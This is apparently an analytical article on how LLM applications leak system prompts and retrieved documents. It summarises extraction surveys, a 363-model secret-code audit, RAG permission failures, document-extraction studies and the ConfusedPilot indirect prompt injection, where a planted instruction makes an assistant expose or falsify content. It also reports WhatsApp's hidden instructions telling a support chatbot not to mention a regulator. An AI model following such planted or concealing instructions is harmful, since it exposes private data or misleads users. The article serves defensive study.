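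A tilt of that size does not explain the published example, in which the rule gets almost no attention. The averages may hide a few very high scores, to which softmax gives disproportionate weight. Two tokens that score 0 and 4 have the same average as two that score 2, but nearly four times the total weight after softmax. The softmax account is arithmetically sound, but the published averages don't show how much of the drift it explains.

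All three models in the study have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. Commercial products often run on much larger models with more training in the instruction hierarchy, and the researchers did not trace attention in those. The study also shows only an association between low attention to the rule and leaks. Something else about a request, such as how harmless it looks, could both draw attention away from the rule and make the model comply. In a later experiment, the researchers trained attention back towards the rule and leaks fell, but the same training taught the models to refuse, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. Serpa and colleagues cite a preliminary 2026 hackathon project by Neelappa and Muke, which supports the explanation by finding that attention to injected instructions causally affects whether a model follows them.

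### Leaks in 1,200 applications

Yang and colleagues also measured how often prompts leak from real products. They took 200 applications, varied in use and popularity, from each of six commercial platforms where developers publish applications built on language models: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi. An automated program sent every application leak requests that security enthusiasts had published, repeating each request ten times. The results therefore show what someone could get by repeatedly sending publicly available requests.

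An outsider usually can't compare a supposed prompt with the original. Where the researchers could reach the developer, they asked for confirmation. Otherwise, they required the same content to appear in at least 7 of the 10 repetitions, and two researchers then had to independently agree that the logs showed a leak.

By these tests, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (89%) leaked. The rate ranged from 81.0% on one platform to 93.5% on another, but the researchers do not say which platform had which rate. Applications on one platform often share a few underlying models, so the survey contains far fewer than 1,200 independent tests of how models behave.

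About 52% of the applications that leaked, or roughly 553, had a secrecy instruction in the prompt. This percentage alone doesn't show how much such instructions help, because the researchers could look for them only in prompts they had obtained. But even if all 136 applications that did not leak also had one, 80% of the applications with an instruction would still have leaked.

Every leaked prompt revealed the application's core tasks and rules, and some revealed much more. The approximate numbers in this table are calculated from the percentages Yang and colleagues report.

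| Content of the leaked prompt | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks and operating rules | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as which tools the application calls and with what inputs | 5.1% | 54 |
| Text from the application's knowledge base, including private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| The developer's personal details, such as a home address or phone number | 2.9% | 31 |
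| Access secrets, such as API keys and private service addresses | 1.6% | 17 |
| The platform's own rules for resisting attacks | 0.8% | 9 |

Earlier surveys found similar rates. OpenAI lets users build tailored versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs. Serpa and colleagues report that Ogundoyin and colleagues examined 14,904 of them in 2025 and found 92.2% vulnerable to prompt extraction. Serpa and colleagues also describe a smaller study by Liu and colleagues, who attacked 36 commercial applications and found 31 vulnerable to prompt injection. The attacks extracted prompts from some of the 31, and ten vendors confirmed the vulnerabilities. Vendor confirmation is better evidence than an outsider's judgement, though the 31 cases also include people using an application's model for their own purposes.

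### Which models kept a planted secret

A survey of applications mixes the effects of the model, the prompt and any filters the platform adds. Serpa and colleagues instead kept the prompt the same and changed only the model. Their audit, Nevan, took its list of models from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. They removed duplicates and froze the list at 363 models on 6 October 2026. An AI agent under a researcher's direction tried to obtain a secret code from each model's system prompt. A program scored each answer by looking for an exact copy of the code. It also hid the code from the agent to keep it from carrying the code from one conversation into another.

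The audit started with all the models and removed each one as soon as it disclosed its code. Each new approach was therefore tried only on the models that had not yet disclosed theirs.

| Stage of the audit | Codes obtained |
|---|---|
| Approaches prepared in advance | 234 |
| Approaches drawn from the research literature | 2 |
| The agent working alone for about 5.5 hours | 59 |
| The researcher directing the agent at the remaining models | 1 |
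| Total | 296 |

Another 17 models could not be tested, for instance because they produced only audio or required proof of age. The remaining 50 answered normally and did not reveal the code in any attempt.

Most of the successful requests asked the model to transform or restate its instructions, while others claimed some authority or presented the task as something else. Few conversations needed more than one message. The funnel can't show which approach is strongest. Suppose approach A goes first and obtains 60 codes from 100 models, and approach B then obtains 20 from the other 40. B looks weaker, but it might also have obtained all 60 codes that A did. The same problem affects the audit's finding that 119 of 300 captures involved French. (The 300 include four models released after the list closed.) The agent tried French before other languages, so French had the easiest targets.

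The list of models that did not reveal the code is more useful to someone choosing a model. It includes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Sonnet 5.5; OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the listed GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models; Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash; and xAI's Grok 4.7. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 were not on the list. The models that revealed the code included Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.5, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which also drove the attacking agent.

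The newest models from the large American laboratories were clearly more resistant than their predecessors. In the stage that the researcher directed, the agent held roughly 2,700 further conversations and obtained only one code. But newer releases were not always more resistant. GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 revealed the code although the earlier GPT-5 had not, and Hermes 4 405B revealed it although its predecessor, the fine-tuned model Hermes 3 405B, had not. Companies that upgrade their model should therefore test the new one with their own prompt, even if the old one passed.

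The planted code also differs from a real prompt in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The code has no meaning, and a model might be less likely to reveal a string that the prompt called a bank password. But the scoring ignored paraphrases and partial copies, so a model that did not reveal the code may still have described its rules freely. A password usually cannot be inferred, but the refusals of one of the 50 models, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, seemed to vary with the attacker's guesses, which might let a patient attacker work out the code without ever seeing it in full.

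Yang and colleagues' rate of 89% and Nevan's 82% measure different things. Nevan counts a model as failing if it failed once in any conversation. For leaks that no developer confirmed, Yang and colleagues' survey of applications required a request to work at least 7 times in 10, so the next visitor with the same public list can probably repeat them. The survey appeared in June 2026, before the release of several models that resisted in Nevan's audit, so its rate may fall as platforms move to newer models. But many developers choose cheaper or older models, which did badly in the audit.

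### Prompts that the model invents

When someone asks a model for its system prompt, the model writes a likely continuation of the conversation. The real prompt is one source for that text. If the application has no system prompt, or training has made the model less likely to copy its prompt, the model can still write something that looks like one. Collections on GitHub, a site for sharing code, contain what their contributors present as the extracted prompts of more than 30 AI products, including the coding tools Cursor, Devin and Replit. Serpa and colleagues counted more than 137,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, on these collections. Once such collections enter training data, a model could recite rules from another company's product.

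The person asking gets no signal that the model has invented a prompt. In many other attacks, the attacker can see whether the model followed the planted instruction. With a prompt leak, the attacker has never seen the real text, so a fluent invention is as convincing as the original. Outsiders could not tell whether the Sydney rules were real until Microsoft confirmed them.

Repeating the request, as Yang and colleagues did, catches many inventions because the model generates a new answer each time. A staff assistant that was inventing the personnel office's extension would rarely give the same number in ten attempts, but it might invent the same opening instruction to be polite and helpful all ten times, because almost every system prompt starts that way. Agreement on an unusual detail is therefore much better evidence that the text is real than agreement on a general one. The researchers'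 results combine leaks confirmed by developers with those that passed the repetition test, so a few of the 1,064 could be inventions that the model repeated consistently. The API keys are unlikely to be invented, at least where a developer later cancelled the key.

A genuine prompt can also vary from one attempt to the next. Some applications insert the date, the user's subscription or a changing list of features each time, and developers revise their prompts. A copy in a public collection may have been accurate when posted and wrong a month later. The pseudonymous blogger claudenews (2026) says in *Leaked prompts are useful, but the article overstates the mystique* that some collected prompts are out of date and others hallucinated. That is plausible, though the post gives no examples. A journalist or competitor who relies on such a copy needs confirmation from outside the model, such as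 a statement from the developer or the prompt's text on the company's own pages.

### What a leaked prompt is worth

The clearest harm comes from exposed credentials. When Yang and colleagues wrote to 368 developers about the leaks, many were surprised that users could obtain a system prompt at all, and some then removed personal information or revoked exposed keys. The developer of the travel planner described earlier cancelled its mapping key. Only about 17 of the 1,064 leaking applications held such secrets, but the damage in those cases did not depend on the attacker's skill.

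The value of a prompt to a competitor is harder to establish. All the leaked prompts in the survey included the task and its rules, which a rival could paste into a similar model within minutes. If an application is little more than a prompt, the prompt may be most of the product. More elaborate products also depend on their documents, checks in ordinary code and adjustments to a particular model, as claudenews argues. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity scores do not measure how useful a leaked prompt is, and they suggest testing whether one helps someone clone an application. Until someone runs that test, large claims about stolen intellectual property rest mainly on how much work the owner put into the prompt.

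A revealed prompt can also help with a further attack by showing which tools an application has and when it refuses requests. Yang and colleagues cite a flaw in Windsurf, an AI coding assistant, in which knowledge of the prompt's logic could help an attacker misuse a tool for reading web pages and steal configuration files. They also cite an email assistant that exposed its prompt and then disclosed other data. Both products had tools or access to a mailbox. An attacker gains less from the prompt of a text-only assistant, mainly a better idea of what it has been given to read and which questions it will refuse. The platform rules in the last row of the table are more useful to an attacker because they describe the defences of a model that many applications share.

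These drawbacks have to be weighed against the public's interest in knowing what a company has told its chatbot to say. In one case in October 2026, Redact, a company that sells software for deleting personal data, found instructions for an AI in the code of WhatsApp's public help pages, where the browser did not display them. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) reports that Redact read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them.

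Most of the instructions were routine, such as notes on which page answers which question. For users who could not delete their account because they had lost their phone or number, the AI was told to explain the waiting periods, which last up to a year in the United States, and not to recommend contacting a data protection authority. *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (The Hacker News, 2026) pointed out that WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe tells users they have the right to complain to a regulator. Another instruction told the AI to stop citing privacy laws such as the GDPR once a user mentioned a lawyer or a court, even if the user raised those laws first.

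WhatsApp told WIRED that the text was meant for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug, which it had fixed. The hidden blocks were gone by 18 October. A spokesperson said the company did not want its support chatbots to offer legal advice. That is a fair reason for the second instruction, since a chatbot that misreads a law can harm someone who is thinking of suing. It is a weaker reason for the first, because telling a user that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and WhatsApp gives the same information in its own policy.

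This case differs from the usual prompt leak because the text came from help pages, and nobody persuaded a model to reveal it. That leaves little doubt that the text is genuine, but it also means the text may have reached the chatbot as retrieved material rather than as its system prompt. Redact has saved copies of the pages, and the Internet Archive has its own copy of the account-deletion page from 9 October, which includes the instruction. Redact read the pages but did not test the chatbot's answers, so nobody outside the company knows whether the chatbot ever followed the instructions.

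The case shows that hidden instructions can affect users who have no other way to learn of them. A locked-out user who heard only about waiting periods would have had no reason to suspect that the chatbot was instructed to leave something out. This kind of exposure is useful because it reveals the rules about how to treat users, and a company could publish those rules without disclosing a password or a customer's document. Outsiders would then not have to work out whether a chatbot's account of its own rules is real.

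## How retrieved documents reach people not entitled to them

A company can usually rewrite its system prompt so that a leak would do little harm, but it can't do that with a personnel file. The source folder has permissions that specify who may read the file, but these are often lost when the text is added to the model's context.

### From the source folder to the context

Suppose one of the staff assistant's 300 personnel chunks is a letter extending a colleague's sick pay from three months to nine. On the file server, only the six people on the folder's access list can open the letter.

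The indexing program, whose account can open every folder, copies the letter's text into the vector database. Unless a developer has written code to copy the letter's access list too, the database copy has no record of who is allowed to read it.

The second copy is a risk even if nobody uses the assistant, since anyone with access to the vector database can read the chunks. Bodea and colleagues call misconfigured access to these databases an overlooked risk, and they found no work on protecting the stored text itself. They point out that people put names, phone numbers and details of legal cases into documents without realising that a program will later index them.

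Copying the access list helps only if the copy is correct. *Context Kubernetes* (2026), which describes a system for supplying company documents to AI agents, reports a test in which 38 of 47 queries returned material from outside the user's role. The leaked items were 37 pieces of HR policy and 39 of finance budgets. According to the paper, a permission check gives no protection if its labels come from the settings of a connector (a program that brings in documents from one source) rather than from the source's own records. A connector that labelled everything on the company's shared drive "internal" would open the sick-pay letter to all 400 employees.

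Copies also go out of date. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between an update to a document's metadata (the information stored about it) and the matching vector update, in a system that stores the two separately. The staff assistant's gap is far longer because its index changes only overnight. If a manager restricts a wiki page at nine in the morning, the assistant can quote it to anyone for the rest of the day. If the program re-indexes only pages whose text has changed, the assistant could keep quoting the page for months, because changing the access list doesn't change the text.

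Retrieval can lose the reader's identity as well. An employee logs in to the staff assistant under their own name, but the application searches the store under a service account, which belongs to the application and can read every chunk. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, describe the same pattern in agents, which call tools with the agent's credentials instead of the user's. They write the missing check as a condition. For a query $q$ from a user $u$, secure retrieval from a store $D$ should return only

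$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q, d) > \theta \ \text{ and } \ P(u, d) = \text{permit}\},$$

where $\theta$ is the minimum relevance and $P$ is the access policy. Basic retrieval applies only the relevance test, and a better search method would not add the other.

A missing permission check matters most when groups with different rights share one store. A supplier that serves 50 companies could give each its own store and model, but its costs would grow with every customer, so sharing is attractive. When Arceo and Narsing tested a shared store without permission checks, 98% to 100% of their probes returned another customer's data. This shows that similarity search alone provides almost no separation between customers. The probes were tests for leaks, however, and the figure counts what the retriever returned before any model wrote an answer, so it does not measure how often an everyday question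 would expose another customer's file.

A developer can add the permission test in the application's own code, but that code can have bugs. *Beyond Similarity Search* simulated such bugs and found leaks in two of 1,000 queries (0.2%). At that rate, the staff assistant would leak in 18 of the 9,000 questions it answers in 90 days, though the rate depends on which bugs the simulation included.

Retrieved text can reach people not entitled to it even when the retrieval itself is correct. Arceo and Narsing warn that applications keep earlier text in a conversation without checking the user's rights again at each turn. Bodea and colleagues warn about stored answers, which an application might reuse to save money when someone else asks the same common question. If one of the six entitled people asks about sick pay first, the next employee to ask could receive an answer drawn from the letter, even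 though the system never retrieved it for that employee.

### A question about sick pay

In this invented example, an employee who is not one of the six asks how long sick pay lasts. The best matches among the 12,000 chunks are as follows.

| Rank | Chunk | Similarity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sick pay policy | 0.86 | All 400 staff |
| 2 | Letter extending a named colleague's sick pay to nine months | 0.83 | Six people |
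| 3 | Payroll guide to sick pay | 0.81 | All 400 staff |
| 4 | Note on another colleague's return to work after surgery | 0.79 | Six people |
| 5 | Advice for managers on long absences | 0.77 | All 400 staff |
| 6 (not retrieved) | When to send in a doctor's note | 0.76 | All 400 staff |

Two of the five retrieved chunks (40%) come from personnel files, which make up only 2.5% of the store. These two chunks also push out text the employee is allowed to read, including the page on doctor's notes.

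The model might answer, without naming anyone, that sick pay lasts three months but that the company recently extended it to nine in one case. In a company of 400, some readers will still know who has been away that long. The employee may also ask how that person got the extension, and that question will probably retrieve the letter again.

Nobody in this example tried to bypass a rule. It is hard to say how often this happens in real companies, because researchers have mostly studied attackers. Bodea and colleagues found much less work on exposure to unauthorised people inside an organisation than on personal details reaching end users.

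Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) come somewhat closer to testing sincere questions in *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation*. They sent open-ended questions about illnesses to an assistant with a medical document store. The assistant gave the symptoms of particular patients, while an ordinary model without the store gave general medical facts. But the questions also pushed the assistant to draw on retrieved documents, so they were not quite what a nurse or patient would type. The study's main extraction rates, over 91% for stores on one subject and 83% for mixed stores, therefore measure the success of a deliberate attack.

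The concern about ordinary questions is based mainly on how retrieval works. A sincere question about sick pay retrieves the same chunks as a malicious one if the two have the same vector. If those chunks include text from a letter the user is not entitled to read, the model is likely to use it in its answer.

### Unauthorised retrieval and excess repetition

In the sick-pay example, the system retrieves the letter for someone who is not allowed to read it, which is unauthorised retrieval. An assistant can also retrieve only permitted chunks but repeat more of them than the question needs, which is excess repetition. This happens if one of the six entitled people asks how to record a phased return to work and the answer includes a colleague's diagnosis, when a sentence on the procedure would be enough.

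Excess repetition is not always a disclosure. The person who asked about the phased return could have opened the file herself, so the answer discloses nothing unless someone else without access sees it. The risk is greater when a company wants to give people answers from a document but not the document itself. A publisher might let subscribers ask about a reference book without giving them its text, or an insurer might let customers ask about claims without showing them the staff manual. Both products have to retrieve the restricted text to give useful answers, so the company can't block it with a permission filter and relies on the model to use the text without reproducing it.

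Research on protecting RAG systems often does not distinguish between these problems. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 papers that proposed a protection and sorted them by what each one measured. The largest group tested whether the system resisted manipulation or attributed its answers to the right documents. Others tested whether restricted documents stayed out of retrieval, or whether answers copied the source. Only 21 papers mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or whether an attacker could reconstruct it. An operator who reads that a product "protects" its documents therefore needs to find out which of these the developers tested.

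Excess repetition can involve facts as well as wording. In a test system built on Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues used a filter that cut the copying of 20-token passages to 0.0%, but an attacker with three queries still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. The sensitive part of the sick-pay letter is a name and a number of months, which the model can state in a few words and in many different ways.

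An answer can reveal something that no single document contains. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a model can combine harmless-looking fragments and so bypass permissions that apply to whole documents. For instance, an office calendar might show that a colleague is away every second Thursday, while a cover rota lists the same dates as medical appointments. All staff may read both pages, so a check on each document separately finds nothing wrong. Few people would compare the two pages, but the assistant does so whenever a question retrieves both.

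### What the extraction studies recovered

Several groups have measured how much of a document store an outsider can copy through the chat window. In their experiments, any user's question can retrieve any chunk, so the results apply to a store with no permission filter, or to one whose owner wants users to have the answers but not the text. With a working filter, an employee who tried to copy the staff assistant's store would get only text they could already open.

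In 2024 Zeng and colleagues showed that retrieval can reduce leaks of a model's training data, but that the documents in the store can leak instead. According to *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua, 2026), one attack extracted 245 private email addresses from the training data without retrieval, and only 2 when the model retrieved from a neutral set of documents. Zeng and colleagues extracted private data from open systems and did not test commercial products.

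Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, tested both. Their attacker could only send messages and read the answers. For the open systems, they filled a store with 1,165 Wikipedia articles that were too new for the models to have learned in training, and compared each answer with the passages the system had retrieved for it. The ten models scored between 46 and 99 on a 0-to-100 measure of overlapping wording. The highest score in each size class rose with model size, and Qwen1.5-Chat-72b copied its passages almost perfectly.

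Training models to follow instructions, which makes them useful, also made them easier to exploit. Models with this training scored about 66 points higher, on average, than versions of the same models without that training. The way the store divided its documents also affected how much leaked. Longer retrieved text gave the attacker more to copy, and for the same total length, a few long chunks leaked more than many short ones. Chunks that ended with a complete sentence leaked more than chunks that broke off in the middle of one, probably because coherent text is easier to continue. An operator would normally choose chunk sizes to get good answers and would have no reason to treat them as a security setting.

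The commercial products were 25 custom GPTs in fields including law, finance and medicine, tested as of March 2024. All 25 leaked text from their document stores, 17 on the first query and the other 8 on the second. Each query extracted about 750 words on average. Two further tests used 100 queries each to measure how much of a whole store could be extracted.

| Store | Size | Recovered with 100 queries | Share |
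|---|---|---|---|
| A Harry Potter novel | 77,000 words | About 32,100 words | 41.7% |
| Recent Wikipedia articles | 1,569,000 words | About 50,400 words | 3.2% |

The attacker took more text from the Wikipedia store than from the novel, but it was a much smaller share because the store is 20 times larger. A company that hears that only 3% of its store leaked therefore also needs to know how many pages that is and what was on them. The novel's rate may be too high, since the model had probably seen the book in training and could have filled in some passages from memory. These GPTs searched their files through a tool, which a text-only assistant doesn't have, but in both cases the retrieved text ends up in the context.

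He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested later commercial models. Their attacker was an ordinary user who did not know which model the application ran on or what the store contained, and who could not add documents. Each store held 1,000 items, either conversations between patients and doctors or emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. The system retrieved ten documents per query. The researchers counted a document $d$ as extracted if at least one answer $r_i$ nearly reproduced it, so the extraction rate after $n$ queries is

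$$\frac{|\{d \in D : \min_{i \le n} \text{dist}(d, r_i) \le 0.1\}|}{|D|}.$$

Here $\text{dist}$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A limit of 0.1 allows small changes such as corrected spelling but excludes loose paraphrases. At ten documents per query, a perfect attacker would need 100 queries to extract every document in the store. The table gives the rates for the medical conversations after about 300 queries. It compares He and colleagues' attack with their re-run of Zeng and colleagues' attack, each with and without an instruction in the system prompt not to disclose the documents.

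| Model | 2024 attack, no instruction | 2024 attack, with instruction | 2025 attack, no instruction | 2025 attack, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.6% | 0.0% | 36.5% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.5% | 1.0% | 49.1% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 0.0% | 48.3% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.6% | 8.0% | 48.7% | 49.4% |

The instruction almost completely stopped the 2024 attack but made almost no difference against an attack from a year later, so testing it only against the 2024 attack would have overstated its protection. The same attack recovered nothing from the models without a store, which shows that the extracted text came from the store.

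All four models are now well behind the current ones. In the audit by Serpa and colleagues, the newest models from the large American laboratories did not reveal a planted code, and they may also resist document extraction better. The audit does not settle this, because there was never a reason for the model to mention the code, whereas a retrieved document is supplied for the model to quote.

Leaks of this kind also occur outside laboratories. GPTs-Filtor, a survey of custom GPTs cited by He and colleagues, found file leakage in 618 of 1,331 GPTs. The 3,645 exposed files included a bank's internal audit records. The developers who uploaded the files may have thought of them as background material for the model.

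Khaderi and colleagues studied ten-turn conversations, which are closer to how people use assistants, but they measured leaks of training data rather than of retrieved documents. They looked for contact details from Enron emails that three older open models had memorised in training. The document store held Wikipedia passages and contained none of those details. With retrieval on, the models disclosed 3.6 to 4.9 times as many details when they had the whole conversation as when the application cleared the history at each turn. Keeping only one earlier turn raised disclosure to about the full-history level.

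These figures are not rates for retrieved documents, so the extraction rates above should not be multiplied by four. The study's counting method is still useful here. In the main experiment, 29% to 53% of the contact details that matched the target list were already in the model's input, so the researchers did not count them as memorised. An operator who finds a colleague's phone number in an answer also has to check whether it was in the input. If it was in a retrieved chunk, the fault is in the company's own document store, and replacing the model would not fix it.

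### Similarity limits and added public documents

The system retrieves the five or ten chunks closest to the query, even when none is very close. An operator might try to stop extraction by having the retriever return only chunks within a certain distance of the query. An attacker who doesn't know what the store contains would then often get nothing.

He et al. tested a range of limits. One limit removed about half of the documents relevant to normal questions, yet the attacker still extracted 24.6% of the store within 100 queries. Without a limit, the attacker extracted between 19% and 30% within 100 queries when the four models had the secrecy instruction. Liu et al. report a similar trade-off from Zeng et al. (2024), in which a distance limit reduced copying but lowered an answer-quality score from 0.39 to 0.13.

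A minimum similarity score would help the staff assistant even less, because the documents that do the most harm if the wrong people see them often match the question closely. The sick-pay letter scores 0.83, higher than the payroll guide, so a minimum of 0.80 would remove the note about surgery and the advice for managers but keep the letter.

The other idea was to dilute the private documents with public ones, so that more of the attacker's queries would retrieve harmless text. He and colleagues mixed the medical conversations with Wikipedia text, in ratios ranging from one public document per five private ones to equal numbers of each. They counted only private documents as extracted. The final extraction rate fell from 44.2% to 33.5% as the public share grew. After 100 queries, the rate was between 21.3% and 23.6% in every mixture, so dilution mostly slowed the later part of the attack.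 Retrieving fewer documents at a time also slows the attacker, since extracting 1,000 documents at five per query takes at least 200 queries, but it means honest users get answers based on fewer documents.

### An assistant that kept its system prompt

An assistant that protects its system prompt can still disclose its documents. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, November 2026) describes a test that the security company Quarkslab carried out for a customer on a customer-support assistant in pre-production, the last stage before release. The assistant refused every direct question about itself and did not reveal its system prompt in hundreds of attempts.

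The testers nevertheless obtained internal procedures written for support staff and the metadata of retrieved documents. They also saw the list of specialised agents behind the assistant, its tools and the inputs it gave them, and the output of the classifier that screened messages for safety.

The refusals did not protect this material because they depended on what the user asked. A rule in the system prompt led the model to refuse anyone who asked about the assistant. The first 129 attempts all did so in some form, and all failed. The requests that worked never asked for the internal material directly, so they did not trigger the rule. Nothing then checked the answer. In the mock-up that El Yadini built to demonstrate the problem, the application passes on whatever the model writes.

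Whether the leak breached confidentiality depends on who was allowed to read the procedures. If the company was content for customers to see them, the leak was embarrassing at most. If they were for staff only but the assistant needed them to help customers, the fault was excess repetition. Any procedure that wasn't needed to answer customers' questions should not have been in the store, and retrieving it was unauthorised retrieval. El Yadini concludes that filtering the answer is the only reliable fix. That may be true for text the assistant has to read, but the company can remove the rest from the store.

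Some of what the assistant exposed depended on its tools and has no counterpart in a text-only deployment. A text-only assistant could still expose the retrieved procedures, because they would be in its context too. The case is a single engagement with an unnamed customer, and El Yadini says the mock-up shows the mechanism, not the success rate. It is still a useful warning to anyone who tests an assistant by asking for its system prompt, because this assistant would have passed that test.

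### Copilot and the confidential label

Early in 2026, restricted text appeared in answers from Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which can search and summarise a user's email. To keep some messages away from it, a company can label them confidential and set a data loss prevention policy, a rule that is meant to stop Copilot from using items with that label.

On 21 January, customers reported that Copilot was summarising emails despite their labels. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes service advisory CW1226324 of 3 February, in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected. By 10 February, Microsoft was rolling out a fix. After the fix reached its own account, Office365ITPros tested Copilot, which acknowledged that an email about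 an invented project existed but declined to give its contents.

This was a conventional vulnerability by any definition, because the code didn't do what the policy specified, and Microsoft could find the error and send every customer a fix. But it was probably less harmful than the staff assistant's answer about sick pay. Microsoft told ITPro that users had written the emails themselves and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). On that account, the text reached no new reader unless a user passed the summary on.

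A permission controls who may read a document, while the Copilot policy is meant to stop the assistant from processing a document even for someone who may read it. According to Microsoft, the permissions worked and the policy failed. The staff assistant has no permission check, so its vendor would have no defect to announce and would not release an update to stop the leak.

Office365ITPros questioned how Microsoft's testing had missed a folder where confidential messages routinely end up. A test for this is easy to write because a labelled email should never appear in anyone's answer. An equivalent test for the staff assistant needs an expected result for each combination of user and chunk, so the company can't write it until it has recovered the access lists that the indexing program didn't copy.

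## How an instruction in one document exposes others

The staff assistant disclosed a colleague's sick leave without anyone trying to cause a leak. Someone who can add a document to the store can cause a leak deliberately by writing an instruction for the model into the document.

For the staff assistant, the document could be a wiki page of mostly ordinary advice about long absences, with an instruction to include details of individual cases. When somebody asks about a long absence, the system retrieves a chunk of this page and the letter extending a colleague's sick pay, because both match the question. The model treats the instruction as part of its task and puts details from the letter into its answer.

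The retriever finds the letter and the model copies from it, so the page's author doesn't need permission to open it, or even need to know that it exists. Any marker between the two chunks is only a convention, like the role labels, so an instruction in one can affect how the model uses the other.

RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out in *ConfusedPilot* that making a model ignore every instruction in retrieved text would also make it less useful. If a user asks for a summary of last season's sales, written according to the company's tutorial, the model has to follow instructions in a retrieved document. The model therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker can word a planted instruction to look as if it does.

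### When only entitled people read the answer

If the person asking about long absences is one of the six who may read personnel files, the planted instruction discloses nothing by adding details from the letter to her answer. It can still do harm by changing the answer. If the page also made the assistant misstate the limit on sick pay, for example, she might refuse someone money they are owed. Security specialists call this a loss of integrity, meaning the information is no longer correct or complete, and treat it separately from a loss of confidentiality.

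Most of the evidence in *ConfusedPilot* is about integrity. The researchers, from the University of Texas at Austin and Symmetry Systems, tested Copilot for Microsoft 365 on documents stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. Their attacker was an employee who could save a document and share it with colleagues but could not control what they asked Copilot.

A false sales report alone had little effect, because Copilot presented the false and genuine figures together, with links to both reports. Once the false report also contained an instruction, Copilot gave only the false figures. Other planted instructions made Copilot leave out its source or refuse to answer questions on the subject.

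To measure how quickly this happened, the researchers repeated the same question until the answer changed. With 100 genuine documents and one planted one, Copilot began giving only the false figures after 74 seconds. With 500 genuine and 50 planted documents, it took 406 seconds. Adding planted documents lengthened the delay, which probably reflects the time Copilot took to index documents. Limiting the attacker's access slowed the attack but didn't stop it: with five planted documents among 500 genuine ones, the delay rose from 336 to 587 seconds when the attacker could open only half of the genuine documents. These times cover only attacks that worked, so they don't measure how often such attacks fail.

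The researchers also kept asking Copilot about text after deleting it. Copilot continued to answer from its indexed copy for an average of 42 seconds after they deleted a planted document, and for 183 seconds after they removed genuine text from a file they otherwise kept. An employee who shares a restricted file by mistake and withdraws it before anyone opens it may believe that no harm was done, even though the index already holds a copy. However, the published times are for deletions, and Copilot might take more or less time to register a change of permissions.

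Deleting the planted document may not stop the false answers, even after it has been removed from the index. If a colleague has saved one of Copilot's false answers in a new report, Copilot can index that report and repeat the figures.

The team presented the work at the DEF CON security conference in 2024. In *ConfusedPilot*, an article for Symmetry Systems, Mandy (2024) reports that Microsoft then contacted the researchers, but he doesn't describe a specific fix. He also writes that the attack affects all major RAG systems. SPARK Lab's *ConfusedPilot*, the university group's page, makes the narrower claim that the group saw the problem in systems using Llama, Vicuna and OpenAI models. It attributes the problem mainly to poor access control, whereas the paper also attributes it to the lack of separation between instructions and data. The paper's explanation fits the main experiment better,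 because the attacker was allowed to save and share the false report. The timings describe Copilot in 2024 and are mostly of historical interest.

### How the altered answer reaches someone else

A planted instruction leads to a disclosure only if the altered answer reaches someone, possibly the person who asked, who isn't allowed to read the text it draws on. In the 90-day review, the staff assistant gave 500 answers with a personnel chunk in the context that the recipient wasn't allowed to read, and 70 of them (14%) revealed something confidential. If the planted wiki page had been in 100 of those contexts and the model had followed it in 60, the company would have had at least 60 leaks from those 100 answers, compared with about 14 expected without the page. The instruction makes an existing access failure worse, and a working permission filter would have prevented all of these leaks.

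With the filter in place, only the six entitled people can retrieve personnel chunks. The expected number of disclosures caused by the page is then

$$E = n \, p_f \, p_o,$$

where $n$ is the number of contexts that contain both the page and a personnel chunk, $p_f$ is the chance that the model follows the instruction, and $p_o$ is the chance that the resulting answer reaches someone not entitled to it. The six asked 40 questions that retrieved personnel chunks. If the page was in 10 of those contexts and the model followed it 40% of the time, there would be four altered answers. If nobody else could see them, $p_o$ would be zero and so would the number of disclosures. If one answer in four was shared by link or read by a support contractor, the company should expect one disclosure.

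Sharing can also put the text back into the store. One of the six might paste a useful answer into a wiki page without noticing the detail about her colleague. That night the indexing program would store it as a wiki chunk that all 400 employees may read, so a permission filter would not block it for any of them. The leak would then no longer depend on the planted instruction.

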